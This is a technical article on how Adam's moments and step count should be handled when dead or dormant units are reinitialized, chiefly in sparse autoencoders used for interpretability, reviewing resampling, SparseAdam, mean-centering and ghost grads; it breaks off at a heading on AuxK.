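# Handling optimizer state when reinitializing dead units during training

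## Dead units, Adam, and what is left behind when weights are replaced

Reinitialization means giving part of a neural network new weights during training. Researchers apply it mainly to units that have stopped responding to their inputs. Such a unit takes up room but adds nothing to the network's output, and new weights give it another chance to learn something useful.

Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two running averages for every weight and a count of the steps taken, and all three affect the size of the next change. Overwriting a weight leaves these numbers unchanged, so they still reflect the old weight's history, and whoever resets the weight has to decide what to do with them.

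### Units and the weights they own

A unit is one hidden neuron, together with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. It adds its bias to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit fires on an input when its output is above zero.

A convenient example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network with one hidden layer that interpretability researchers use to decompose a language model's activations. Single neurons in a language model often respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Towards Monosemanticity* that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs to reconstruct the activations of a 512-neuron layer as sums of a few "features", each of which is one unit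 of the SAE. They argue that the typical feature, unlike the typical neuron, has a meaning a person can state. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 features.

For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

```
x̄ = x − b_d
f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average over inputs of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i )
```

The encoder W_e and its biases b_e determine which features fire and how strongly. The decoder W_d turns those firing strengths f into a reconstruction x̂ of the input. The model subtracts the offset b_d from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity so that few features fire at once. The columns of W_d, each of unit length, form the dictionary.

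The parameters specific to feature i are therefore row i of W_e, entry i of b_e and column i of W_d. With 512 inputs, that is 512 + 1 + 512 = 1,025 numbers. All features share only b_d.

### Dead and dormant units

Write w_i for the encoder row of feature i, b_i for its bias, d_i for its decoder column and z_i for the sum that goes into its ReLU. On a single input, the chain rule gives these gradients:

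```
for d_i:   2 (x̂ − x) f_i
for z_i:   2 d_i · (x̂ − x) + λ    if z_i > 0,   otherwise 0
for w_i:   (gradient for z_i) × x̄
for b_i:   (gradient for z_i)
```

When the feature does not fire, z_i is not positive and f_i is zero, so all three of its parameters get a gradient of exactly zero. If it fires on nothing in a batch, its average gradient over the batch is zero too, however large the reconstruction error is and even if the column d_i points in exactly the direction that would reduce the error. Such a feature can fire again only if something other than its own gradient raises z_i above zero. This might be a rare kind of input, momentum left over in the optimizer, or a shift in b_d, which still gets updates through the other features.

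A dead unit is one that has not fired on any input over a stated window of training, so whether a unit counts as dead depends on the window's length. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. They also found a cluster of features that fire on roughly one token in ten million, almost none of them interpretable. Such a feature would fire about ten times within the window and so count as alive.

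Reinforcement learning researchers use a looser category. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by its average absolute activation, divided by the mean of the same quantity over its layer:

```
s_i = E|h_i| / (mean over the layer of E|h_k|)
```

Here h_i is the neuron's activation and E is an average over inputs. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. Most of their reset experiments use τ = 0.1, which selects neurons with at most a tenth of the layer's average activity, since the scores in a layer average one. With τ = 0 and ReLU, a dormant neuron is dead, at least on the sampled inputs. With a higher threshold, a dormant neuron may still fire occasionally and receive gradients, so its optimizer state may be recent, while a dead unit's state dates from before it stopped firing.

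### Adam

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out the algorithm. At step t, for each weight θ with gradient g, it computes

```
m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

Both m and v start at zero, and the first step has t = 1. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. PyTorch's *Adam* documentation lists the same defaults.

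The first moment m is a running average of the weight's gradients, which smooths out noise between batches. With β₁ = 0.9, it covers roughly the last ten steps. The second moment v is a running average of the squared gradients, and with β₂ = 0.999 it covers roughly the last thousand steps. The square root of v measures how large this weight's gradients usually are.

Dividing m̂ by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same. The learning rate α is therefore an approximate limit on how far a weight moves in one step. Kingma and Ba compare this limit to a trust region, the area around the current weights where the current gradient is still a good guide. Weights whose gradients keep changing sign move less than α, because the gradients cancel in m while their squares add up in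 v.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It hardly matters for a weight with ordinary gradients, but it can matter for one whose v has shrunk almost to zero.

The divisions by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ are the bias correction. Because the averages start at zero, they are too small at first. Written out, the second moment after t steps is

```
v = (1 − β₂) Σ β₂^(t−i) g_i²,   summed over i = 1 … t
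```

The coefficients in this sum add up to 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is less than one. If the mean square of the gradients holds steady, v is on average 1 − β₂ᵗ times that mean square, so dividing v by 1 − β₂ᵗ corrects it. The same reasoning applies to m. At the first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². The corrections turn these into g and g², and the weight moves by α.

The correction then fades, dropping below one percent after 44 steps for m and after about 4,600 for v. From then on, the value of t has almost no influence on training. But the formula assumes that the averages began at zero t steps ago. This holds for every weight in an ordinary run, but not for a weight whose averages someone resets to zero at step 25,000, when Bricken and colleagues first replaced their dead features.

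### One step count for a whole matrix

The equations apply to each weight separately, but common software keeps one step count for a whole array of weights. According to the PyTorch page, the optimizer saves its state "per parameter", and a parameter in PyTorch is a whole array, such as the full encoder matrix. The annotated code in *Adam Optimizer*, a labml tutorial page, shows the usual layout, with an array of zeros in the parameter's shape for the running average of gradients and a single number for the steps taken. For an SAE with 4,096 features on 512 neurons, W_e has 2,097,152 weights, so Adam keeps that many values each of m and v, and one t.

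A single feature thus has no step count of its own, so restarting the bias correction for one feature requires a separate counter. Resetting the counter for the whole matrix would apply the start-of-training correction to the mature averages of every live feature. This would multiply m by 10 and √v by about 32, shrinking those features' next steps to about a third of the proper size.

Because the array is shared, Adam also keeps processing dead units. PyTorch's optimizer skips a parameter that has no gradient but runs the usual step on one whose gradient is zero. A dead feature's encoder row has a zero gradient, but it belongs to a matrix whose other rows have nonzero gradients, so Adam updates it at every step and its m and v decay toward zero.

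*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats Adam's state as part of the neuron, which becomes a triple (θ, m, v), because its framework allows no separate memory. In these terms, a reinitialization that overwrites only the weights θ leaves the moments m and v stale, since they describe gradients that the unit's present weights never received.

### Where weights get replaced

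In sparse training, most of a network's connections stay switched off to save memory and computation. Dynamic methods periodically prune a fraction of the active weights and switch on ("regrow") the same number elsewhere. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects language models trained with Adam. Here individual weights restart, and there is usually no stale state to clear because a newly regrown weight has no moments. The problem is instead choosing initial values for those moments.

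In reinforcement learning, an agent's training targets shift as it learns, and Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant neurons grows during training. Their method, ReDo, regularly checks for these neurons and draws new incoming weights for them from the original initialization distribution. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so a recycled neuron doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those weights.

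Continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks, has a similar practice. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) introduced continual backpropagation, which reinitializes a small fraction of the less-used units after each example. The field's concern is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn anything new. *SingularClip* (2026) counts dormant neurons and out-of-date optimizer statistics as separate mechanisms behind this loss. Under Adam, reinitializing a dormant unit can fix the first problem but leave the unit with out-of-date statistics. In work on sparse networks, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) called a related difficulty "stale momentum" in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*.

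In SAEs, reinitializing dead units is called resampling. Bricken and colleagues resampled four times in a run of a million steps, pointing each dead feature at an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Each dead feature leaves the dictionary with one fewer direction than it could hold, so people who train SAEs care about the outcome of resampling beyond its effect on the loss.

### Four ways to treat the old state

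The choices are what values to give m and v at the reset and which step count to use for bias correction afterwards. The global step is the number of updates since training began, and the local step is the number since this unit or weight was reinitialized.

| Option | m and v after the reset | Step count in the bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | whatever the old weights left | global |
| Zero, global step | zero | global |
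| Zero, local step | zero | local, starting from 1 |
| Borrow | values taken from elsewhere, such as an average over living units | global |

Keeping the state requires no work, and it happens by default when a programmer overwrites the weights and forgets about the optimizer. Zeroing the moments under the global step removes the stale information but also breaks the assumption behind the bias correction, so the first steps are too large, which is the cold start that Xiao and colleagues describe. A local step restores the assumption but requires an extra counter. Borrowing avoids the zeros by treating the new weights as if they had a history like their neighbours', which may not be a good guess.

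Published descriptions do not always make clear which option was used. Bricken and colleagues' resampling procedure ends by resetting the Adam parameters "for every modified weight and bias term", which is consistent with either a global or a local step. AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method* clears the state for each dead feature's encoder row, bias and decoder column because, according to its documentation, the running averages "will be incorrect if the parameters are changed". The documentation covers the averages of the gradients and of their squares, but not the step count. A reader who follows it using the standard PyTorch layout would most likely zero the moments and keep the global step.

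## What Adam does to a unit that has stopped firing

How much stale state a dead unit carries depends on how long ago it stopped firing. While the gradient is zero, Adam adds nothing to the averages m and v, but it still multiplies m by 0.9 and v by 0.999 at every step. The leftover m keeps moving the unit's weights for a few dozen steps. Over the following thousands of steps, v shrinks as well, and the weights become oversensitive to any new gradient.

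### Drift in the first fifty steps

Take a weight with moments m₀ and v₀ at the moment its unit falls silent, late enough in training that the bias correction no longer matters. After n silent steps,

```
m = 0.9ⁿ m₀
v = 0.999ⁿ v₀
size of the n-th silent step = α × (m₀ / √v₀) × (0.9 / √0.999)ⁿ
total drift ≈ 9 α × (m₀ / √v₀)
```

The numerator shrinks much faster than the denominator, so each step is about ten percent smaller than the one before.

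The ratio m₀/√v₀ measures how consistently the recent gradients agreed in direction. It is 1 if they were all equal, and typically about 0.23 in size if they were pure noise. A weight with a ratio of 0.3 drifts by a total of about 2.7α, half of it in the first seven steps and nearly all of it in the first fifty. With α = 0.001, the total is 0.0027. The entries of a unit-length vector of 512 weights are typically about 0.044 in size, so this drift would change a typical entry by about 6 percent.

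This change is small, but it often pushes the sum that goes into the unit's ReLU further below zero, because the leftover m comes from gradients that were already lowering that sum when the unit stopped firing.

The same thing happens under plain momentum, which keeps m but does not divide by √v. Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, analyze a least-squares model in which each input is present only with some probability p. When a batch lacks the input, the running average shrinks and the weights still move. If the input is rare, each gradient decays out of a short average before the next one arrives, while a longer average keeps moving the weights along old gradients for longer. This drift does no lasting harm in their model, where momentum at a fixed learning rate never raises the error at which training settles. But the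 model is linear and has no region in which a unit stops learning, so drift cannot kill a unit in it.

### Oversensitivity after several thousand steps

Now suppose that the unit fires again after n silent steps and the weight receives a gradient as large as its old ones. The new gradient enters m with a weight of 0.1 and v with a weight of only 0.001. Leaving aside whatever remains of the old m, the weight moves by

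```
α × 0.1 / √(0.999ⁿ + 0.001)
```

| Silent steps | Share of m left | Share of v left | Movement from one new gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.10α |
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.10α |
| 1,000 | none | 37% | 0.16α |
| 5,000 | none | 0.7% | 1.1α |
| 6,900 | none | 0.1% | 2.2α |
| 12,500 | none | 0.0004% | 3.2α |

After about 6,900 silent steps, 0.999ⁿ has fallen to 0.001, so what v retains from the past weighs no more than one new gradient. After a longer silence, v comes mostly from the new gradient, and the movement levels off at 0.1α/√0.001, or about 3.2α. This is 32 times what the same gradient would have contributed while the unit was active.

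The last row corresponds to the window after which Bricken and colleagues resampled their SAE features. By then v is about 4 millionths of its old value, and m is smaller by a factor of roughly 10⁵⁷². For a unit that has been dead this long, the step count matters much more than the leftover moments. The first gradient moves the weight by 3.156α if the programmer keeps both moments, and by 3.162α if the programmer zeroes them but keeps the global step count. Restarting the step count as well reduces the movement to α.

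The calculation assumes that the new weights receive gradients as large as the old ones did. With gradients ten times smaller, the v remaining after 12,500 steps still cuts the first movement from 3.2α to 2.7α. With gradients ten times larger, the old v stops mattering after about 2,300 steps instead of 6,900.

### When the moments have not faded

A shorter window leaves much more of v. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, count an SAE feature as dead if it has not fired over 10 million tokens. They train on 4,096 tokens at a time, so the window lasts about 2,440 steps and leaves v at 9 percent of its old value. A weight reinitialized then would move by 0.34α on its first gradient if it kept the old v, and by 3.2α if the programmer zeroed the moments and kept the global step. With batches eight times as large, the same 10 million tokens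 would pass in 305 steps and leave 74 percent of v. Anyone who defines death in tokens has to convert the window into optimizer steps to judge how stale the state is.

Units that still fire occasionally never reach the end of the table. If a unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it fires somewhere in a batch of B inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^B. With batches of 8,192 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in ten million, like those in the low-frequency cluster that Bricken and colleagues found, would fire in about one batch in 1,220. Between firings, v falls to about 30 percent of its earlier value. If the firings were evenly spaced and the gradients equal, each one would move a weight by 2.7α immediately and by about another 24α over the silent steps that follow. This drift is large because a single gradient dominates m while v remains small. A dead-unit check may count such a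 unit as alive even though its weights change abruptly each time it fires.

Some units still receive gradients after they stop firing. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two methods that deliberately provide these gradients. AuxK adds an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live features. The ghost gradients method backpropagates through a reconstruction computed from the dead features. Both methods keep a dead feature's moments up to date, but the moments reflect the auxiliary gradients rather than those the feature would get from the main loss once it fires.

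If the loss includes a term that penalizes large weights, a dead unit's weights get a gradient from that term alone. Once the old v has faded, Adam scales this gradient up, so each weight shrinks by about α per step however weak the penalty is, as long as the gradient is well above ε. Adam does not rescale weight decay that is applied directly to the weights, outside its averages.

Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread, can also let gradients reach a unit that has stopped firing. The unit's input sum affects the mean and spread even when it is negative, so it still influences the other units. According to *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024), adaptive optimizers turn these gradients into substantial updates, which gives units that look dead a good chance of firing again.

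The remaining exception is ε, which Adam adds to √v in the denominator of its update. After a long run of zero gradients, one gradient g brings √v to about 0.03 times the size of g, so the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ matters only for gradients below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷. A much larger ε would keep the denominator from getting so small and would reduce the first step.

### Where the term "stale momentum" comes from

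Bricken, Davies and colleagues coined the term in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* and investigated the problem in an appendix. Their network has one hidden layer with a Top-K rule, which keeps only the k most active neurons on for each input. A neuron that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient. To avoid neurons that are dead from the start, they began training with every neuron on and gradually lowered k.

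They noticed the problem while training directly on the pixels of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The full Top-K rule took effect at around epoch 200. After that, the number of dead neurons, meaning those that fired on no training or validation image, kept rising with Adam and RMSProp (an optimizer that divides by √v but keeps no m). This did not happen with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, or with SGD with momentum. The result held across learning rates.

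The team also recorded the updates each optimizer applied to neurons that were silent in a given batch. Adam made the largest updates and SGD with momentum made smaller ones, but even Adam's were 5 to 10 times smaller than the average update to a live neuron.

| Optimizer | Keeps m | Divides by √v | Moves silent neurons | Kills neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | no | no | no |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | yes | no |
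| RMSProp | no | yes | no | yes |
| Adam | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In this comparison, neuron deaths were associated with the division by √v rather than with drift. RMSProp killed neurons without moving silent ones, while SGD with momentum moved silent neurons and killed none. Bricken, Davies and colleagues likewise believed that the sudden large updates when a neuron fires again do more damage than the drift while it is silent. When they tracked all the updates to individual neurons, they saw the largest spikes under RMSProp and Adam, particularly after a neuron had been silent for a while. They published the trace of one neuron, chosen from ten as representative, which illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

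Drift still hurt performance when the network went on to learn a series of tasks. SGD with momentum did worse than plain SGD, though better than Adam or RMSProp. Dead neurons were also easy to miss, because an ordinary ReLU network trained on the same pixels with Adam or RMSProp lost up to 95 percent of its neurons with only minor effects on accuracy.

To isolate the cause, the team simulated a single weight that received a gradient of 0.2 at a few scattered steps and zero at all others. After a long gap, Adam's update (before multiplying by the learning rate) was about 1, or 5 times the gradient. RMSProp's was about 10, or 50 times the gradient. Under SGD with momentum, the amplification disappeared as the gap grew.

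These multiples depend on the scale of the raw gradient, which Adam and RMSProp remove. A raw gradient of 0.02 would have given multiples of 50 and 500 from the same two updates. Comparing each update with the optimizer's normal range is more informative. For both optimizers, a constant gradient gives an update of 1. RMSProp's spike is ten times that, while Adam's is equal to it.

The paper is also inconsistent about β₂, giving 0.999 in the discussion of the simulation and 0.99 in the list of settings beside the equations. With the standard bias correction, 0.99 reproduces the factor of 5, and 0.999 would give about 16. The printed equations do not show which value is right, because they omit the exponent t in the bias correction and, taken literally, give a factor of 5 for either value. With Adam's usual β₂ of 0.999, the spike is 3.2 times the normal update, as in the table of silent steps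 above.

The spike occurs because v has decayed by the time the new gradient arrives and then grows slowly, adding a thousandth of the squared gradient per step if β₂ is 0.999. The explanation given with the simulation is also partly wrong. It attributes the spike to a denominator that stays large long after the numerator has faded, but a large denominator would make the next update smaller.

The name "stale momentum" therefore covers two different problems, and only the first involves momentum in the usual sense. After a gap of ten steps, the appendix's opening example, 35 percent of m and 99 percent of v remain, so the next update still points partly in an old direction but has a sensible size. After a gap of several thousand steps, the old direction is gone and the size is wrong.

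### Whether the second moment kills neurons

Later work also points to the division by √v. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, encouraged neurons to die so that they could remove them and shrink the network. In an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR10, they found markedly more dead neurons with Adam than with SGD with momentum. Over 99 percent of the neurons that died under Adam never recovered, while about 75 percent of those that died under SGD with momentum were still dead when training finished.

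The appendix "Adam is a Neuron Killer" attributes the difference to the second moment, v, because it considers v the only significant difference between the two optimizers. It suggests that neurons close to death receive very small gradients, so v shrinks until ε dominates the denominator. A few noisier gradients could then produce huge random steps. (The appendix describes this as multiplying the learning rate by ε, but Adam divides by ε, which is why the steps would be huge.) It predicts that a larger ε would keep more neurons alive, and notes that reinforcement learning researchers often use one. The paper does not test this, and its experiments do not separate the effect of v from the effects of the other settings that differ between the two optimizers.

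In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorize random labels for 5,000 images of handwritten digits, and drew new labels each time it finished. As the network memorizes a set of labels, its gradients shrink, and so does v. New labels then bring large gradients, to which m responds much faster than v. With β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units stopped responding. With β₂ = 0.9 and a constant of 0.001 added to v inside the square root, the network did not collapse.

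This supports the general mechanism, but Lyle and colleagues changed both settings together, so the result does not show that a larger ε is enough. Lowering β₂ should help by itself, because the largest step one gradient can cause after a long run of zero gradients is α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂). With β₁ = 0.9, that is 3.2α for a β₂ of 0.999, α for 0.99 and about 0.3α for 0.9.

A decayed v can destabilize training even when no unit has stopped firing. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Adam to minimize ½θ² for a single number θ. The loss fell steadily at first, and v fell with the shrinking gradient. The ratio α/√v therefore grew, and each time it reached about 38, the loss shot up. This matches the theoretical limit above which momentum becomes unstable on this problem, 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. They found the same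 pattern in larger networks, including language models, and lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

These studies are good evidence that a v much smaller than the current gradients can destabilize training. The evidence that it kills individual units is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparisons between optimizers that also differ in other ways.

### Freezing the state during silence

One possible remedy is to leave m and v unchanged while a unit is silent. SparseAdam, a variant of Adam in PyTorch, updates a weight and its moments only when the gradient is not zero. Bricken, Davies and colleagues mentioned it but left testing it to others. They doubted that it would solve the larger problem, because they thought it would stop the drift but not the spikes.

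Their doubt does not fit the arithmetic well. A frozen v keeps its old value until the unit fires again, so a gradient of the old size causes an update of the usual size. The spike remains only if the new gradients are much larger than the old ones, or if the unit has received very few gradients so far. In the second case, an implementation with one step count for the whole array would apply almost no bias correction to a feature that first fires at step 5,000, so its first update would still be 3.2α. SparseAdam does preserve the old direction, because the first update after a silence of any length takes 90 percent of m from the gradients before the silence.

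Wang and colleagues have since tried SparseAdam on large SAEs. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features on the output of an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 features active per token. At 1 million features, 87 percent were dead with the standard method and fewer than 1 percent with the new one, which also had the lowest reconstruction error.

Wang and colleagues got this improvement by combining SparseAdam with a new initialization, which starts the features in the directions along which the layer's output varies most. At 32,768 features, the initialization alone cut the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4 under ordinary Adam, so stale moments are very unlikely to have been the main cause of death at that size. At 1 million features, the initialization alone still left many features dead, more than AuxK did, and adding SparseAdam removed nearly all of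 them. This last comparison is the best evidence for SparseAdam, although the learning rate also changed, from 0.00004 to 0.00006, because they tuned it separately for each optimizer.

It makes sense that the benefit appears mainly in large dictionaries, because each feature fires less often. With 4,096 tokens per batch and 50 active features per token, each batch produces 204,800 firings. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, the average feature fires about 13 times per batch, and the two optimizers behave almost identically. In a dictionary of one million, the average feature fires about once every five batches.

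If a feature receives gradients of similar size in a fraction q of batches, and q is well above 0.001, √v settles near √q times the size of those gradients. Under ordinary Adam, each firing then moves a weight by about α/√q, including the drift that follows. This is 2.2α for a feature that fires in one batch in five and 10α for one that fires in one in a hundred. Under SparseAdam it is about α in both cases. SparseAdam may therefore help largely because it takes smaller steps for rare features. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a lower learning rate for those features would work as well.

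Under Adam, both moments shrink while a silent feature's gradient is zero. The feature receives an oversized update when it next fires because v has shrunk, not because its momentum "continues to accumulate" until then, as they claim.

If a unit has been dead for a long time, ordinary Adam will have decayed most of its old m and v by the time someone reinitializes it. SparseAdam leaves m and v unchanged while the unit is dead, so the new weights will be updated using the old m and v unless the programmer clears them.

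## Deciding whether to reinitialize at all

Oversized Adam updates are only one cause of dead features. Reinitializing a feature helps only if the same cause won't kill it again, so the cause should be clear before any reset. The cause also determines how much stale optimizer state there is to deal with.

### Features that are dead before training starts

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou trained SAEs with identical settings on the activations of many models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every input.

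These dimensions give the activations a large mean μ. At initialization the biases are zero, so the sum that goes into feature i's ReLU is

```
z_i = w_i · μ  +  w_i · (x − μ)
```

Only the second term depends on the input, so if the first is sufficiently negative, no input can raise z_i above zero. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be dead when its first term is positive, because the few features best aligned with μ take the k places on every input.

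The severity measure is γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For a randomly drawn encoder row, both terms of z_i are roughly normal, and the spread of the first is γ times that of the second. Over N inputs, the second term gets up to about C standard deviations above zero, with C ≈ 4.26 for N = 100,000. A feature is dead if its first term is too low for that to make up the difference, which gives

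```
share never above zero:      Φ(−C/γ)
share never in the top k:    Φ(t_k − C/γ),   with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of features. The second formula is an approximation that becomes accurate above γ ≈ 3.

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 50 | 47% | 99% |

γ is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. Simon, Adams and Zou tested γ on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Before training, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that never rise above zero and 0.89 with the share that never reach the top k. The first formula predicts too many dead features when activations have heavy tails, because a few extreme inputs activate features it counts as dead.

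Training can revive these features only by changing parameters that still receive gradients. In simulated data with γ = 20, features that had merely missed the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active features reduced their own activations. Features with permanently negative sums could not revive until the shared offset b_d learned μ, and after two million steps b_d had covered only about 90 percent of the distance to μ. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of all features were still dead at that point.

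Adam's step limit helps explain the delay. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in their sweep on real models, an entry of b_d can move by roughly 100 in 100,000 steps. The mean of AlphaFold3's activations has a length of about 80,000. Even if that mean were spread evenly over the model's 384 dimensions, each entry would have to move about 4,100. Encoder weights need much smaller changes to have the same effect, because the large inputs multiply them.

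A feature that has never fired has m = v = 0, so keeping its moments and zeroing them come to the same thing.

New weights would not solve the problem either. A feature with new random weights would be about as likely to die as the original. Resampling points a feature at a badly reconstructed input, but while b_d is far from μ, every input consists largely of the same offset, so the feature would fire on nearly all of them.

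Mean-centering fixes this by starting b_d at the center of the activations, which removes the constant term. At initialization, it cut the dead share from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3 and from 83 percent to near zero on ESM3, a protein model. The surviving features were also more useful. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 captured 73. Centered features receive gradients from the first steps, when Adam's bias correction is right for them, so their Adam state builds up normally.

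In some models, the choice of center affects how many features die. A few tokens with very large activations can pull the arithmetic mean far from the typical token. On one layer of ModernBERT-Large, 34.5 percent of features were dead without centering, 88.3 percent with the arithmetic mean, and none with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

Centering was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 directions carry 99 percent of the variance. Features that don't line up with those directions rarely reach the top k, and 73 percent were still dead after centering. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, eliminated these dead features.

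### Features that die during training

A feature can also start alive and die because of the sparsity penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describes features that never learned a useful decoder direction. If a feature's decoder direction d_i is mostly unrelated to the reconstruction error, the error term in the gradient for its activation z_i averages out to about zero. The constant λ from the sparsity penalty remains and lowers z_i every time the feature fires.

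Simon, Adams and Zou tested four strengths of the penalty on a centered SAE trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. No features were dead from a mean offset at the start, but about 80 percent died under the strongest penalty. Their evidence on learning rates is less clear. According to the text, a high rate alone killed over 90 percent of features on synthetic data, with or without centering. But according to the caption for the same experiment, under 6 percent died with centering across the full range of rates.

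*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the dictionary. The ideal activations for an input minimize the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. When many dictionary vectors point in similar directions, a small change in the input can abruptly shift the ideal activations from one set of features to another. An encoder with a single linear layer and a ReLU cannot reproduce such jumps, and some features end up below zero before the ReLU on every input.

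Their remedy changes the penalty to weigh frequently active features less, and adds a term in the squared activations that makes the ideal solution vary smoothly. On synthetic data with 1,024 strongly overlapping dictionary vectors in 256 dimensions, a TopK SAE lost over 95 percent of its features, while the new design lost about 41 percent. They trained every model without auxiliary losses, including those that usually help TopK.

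The starvation in this experiment may also partly reflect the mean-offset problem. The dictionary vectors overlap because they share a common component, which gives the data a large mean if their coefficients are nonnegative, as SAE activations are. Repeating the experiment on centered data would show how much of the starvation remains.

The new penalty doesn't give an inactive feature any gradient, so m and v decay as they do in ordinary training. But it adds a third running average, of each feature's activation, which sets that feature's penalty. A feature that stays inactive ends up with the maximum penalty. Anyone who reinitialized it would have to reset this average too, or the new weights would start with that penalty.

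### Ghost grads

Some methods leave a dead feature's weights in place and supply a gradient that can revive it. Jermyn and Templeton proposed one, ghost grads, in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). At each training step, the method

1. runs the SAE as usual and records the reconstruction error x − x̂;
2. runs it again with only the dead features (those that have not fired for two million tokens), using an exponential function in place of the ReLU;
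3. scales the output of this second run to half the length of the error;
4. measures the mean squared difference between the error and the scaled output;
5. rescales this number to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss.

The method treats both scale factors as constants when computing gradients. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a feature with a negative sum receives a gradient. Because the scaled output is shorter than the error it is meant to match, training tends to raise the dead features' sums until they fire.

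Jermyn and Templeton reported that their method left very few dead features, often none, and gave results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live features. It roughly doubled the computation, but they judged this worthwhile because more than half the features in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

Anthropic became less confident in ghost grads within weeks. In February, it disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training. Removing the bug made the loss worse. The same update described ghost grads as a big improvement on one-layer models but said they made little difference on larger ones in initial experiments. The March 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported that, after other changes and bug fixes, several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. Anthropic added notes to the January and February posts referring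 readers to the March update for its changed view of ghost grads.

A replication in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* was also less favorable. Ghost grads kept features alive but typically did worse than resampling. The replication compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features per input and measured how well the language model performed when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations. The pattern held from a one-layer model up to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

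The team derived the gradient and found a likely flaw in ghost grads. Each dead feature receives a larger gradient when fewer features are dead, so a lone dead feature in a wide SAE could get one orders of magnitude larger than if many were dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead features made ghost grads competitive with resampling. It also removed the benefit of treating every feature as dead at the start, which suggests that Anthropic's bug had helped by shrinking each feature's share of the gradient.

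Adam's second moment, v, may explain why the size of the ghost gradients matters. While a feature receives only ghost gradients, Adam divides out their scale, but v still reflects them when the feature fires again. If they were 100 times as large as the gradients from the main loss, v would be 10,000 times too large, and the main loss would at first move the weights at about a hundredth of the normal speed. The excess would take about 9,200 steps to decay. Google DeepMind's experiments do not test this explanation.

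Supposedly dead features caused a different problem when they occasionally fired strongly. The exponential turned their large sums into enormous outputs, which made training diverge. Capping the exponential at one solved this.

Ghost grads also fail on features with a large mean offset. Simon, Adams and Zou suspect the exponential causes this, since its slope is tiny when the sum is far below zero. At a sum of −20, the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and Adam can compensate for a small gradient only while the gradient is well above ε.

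### AuxK
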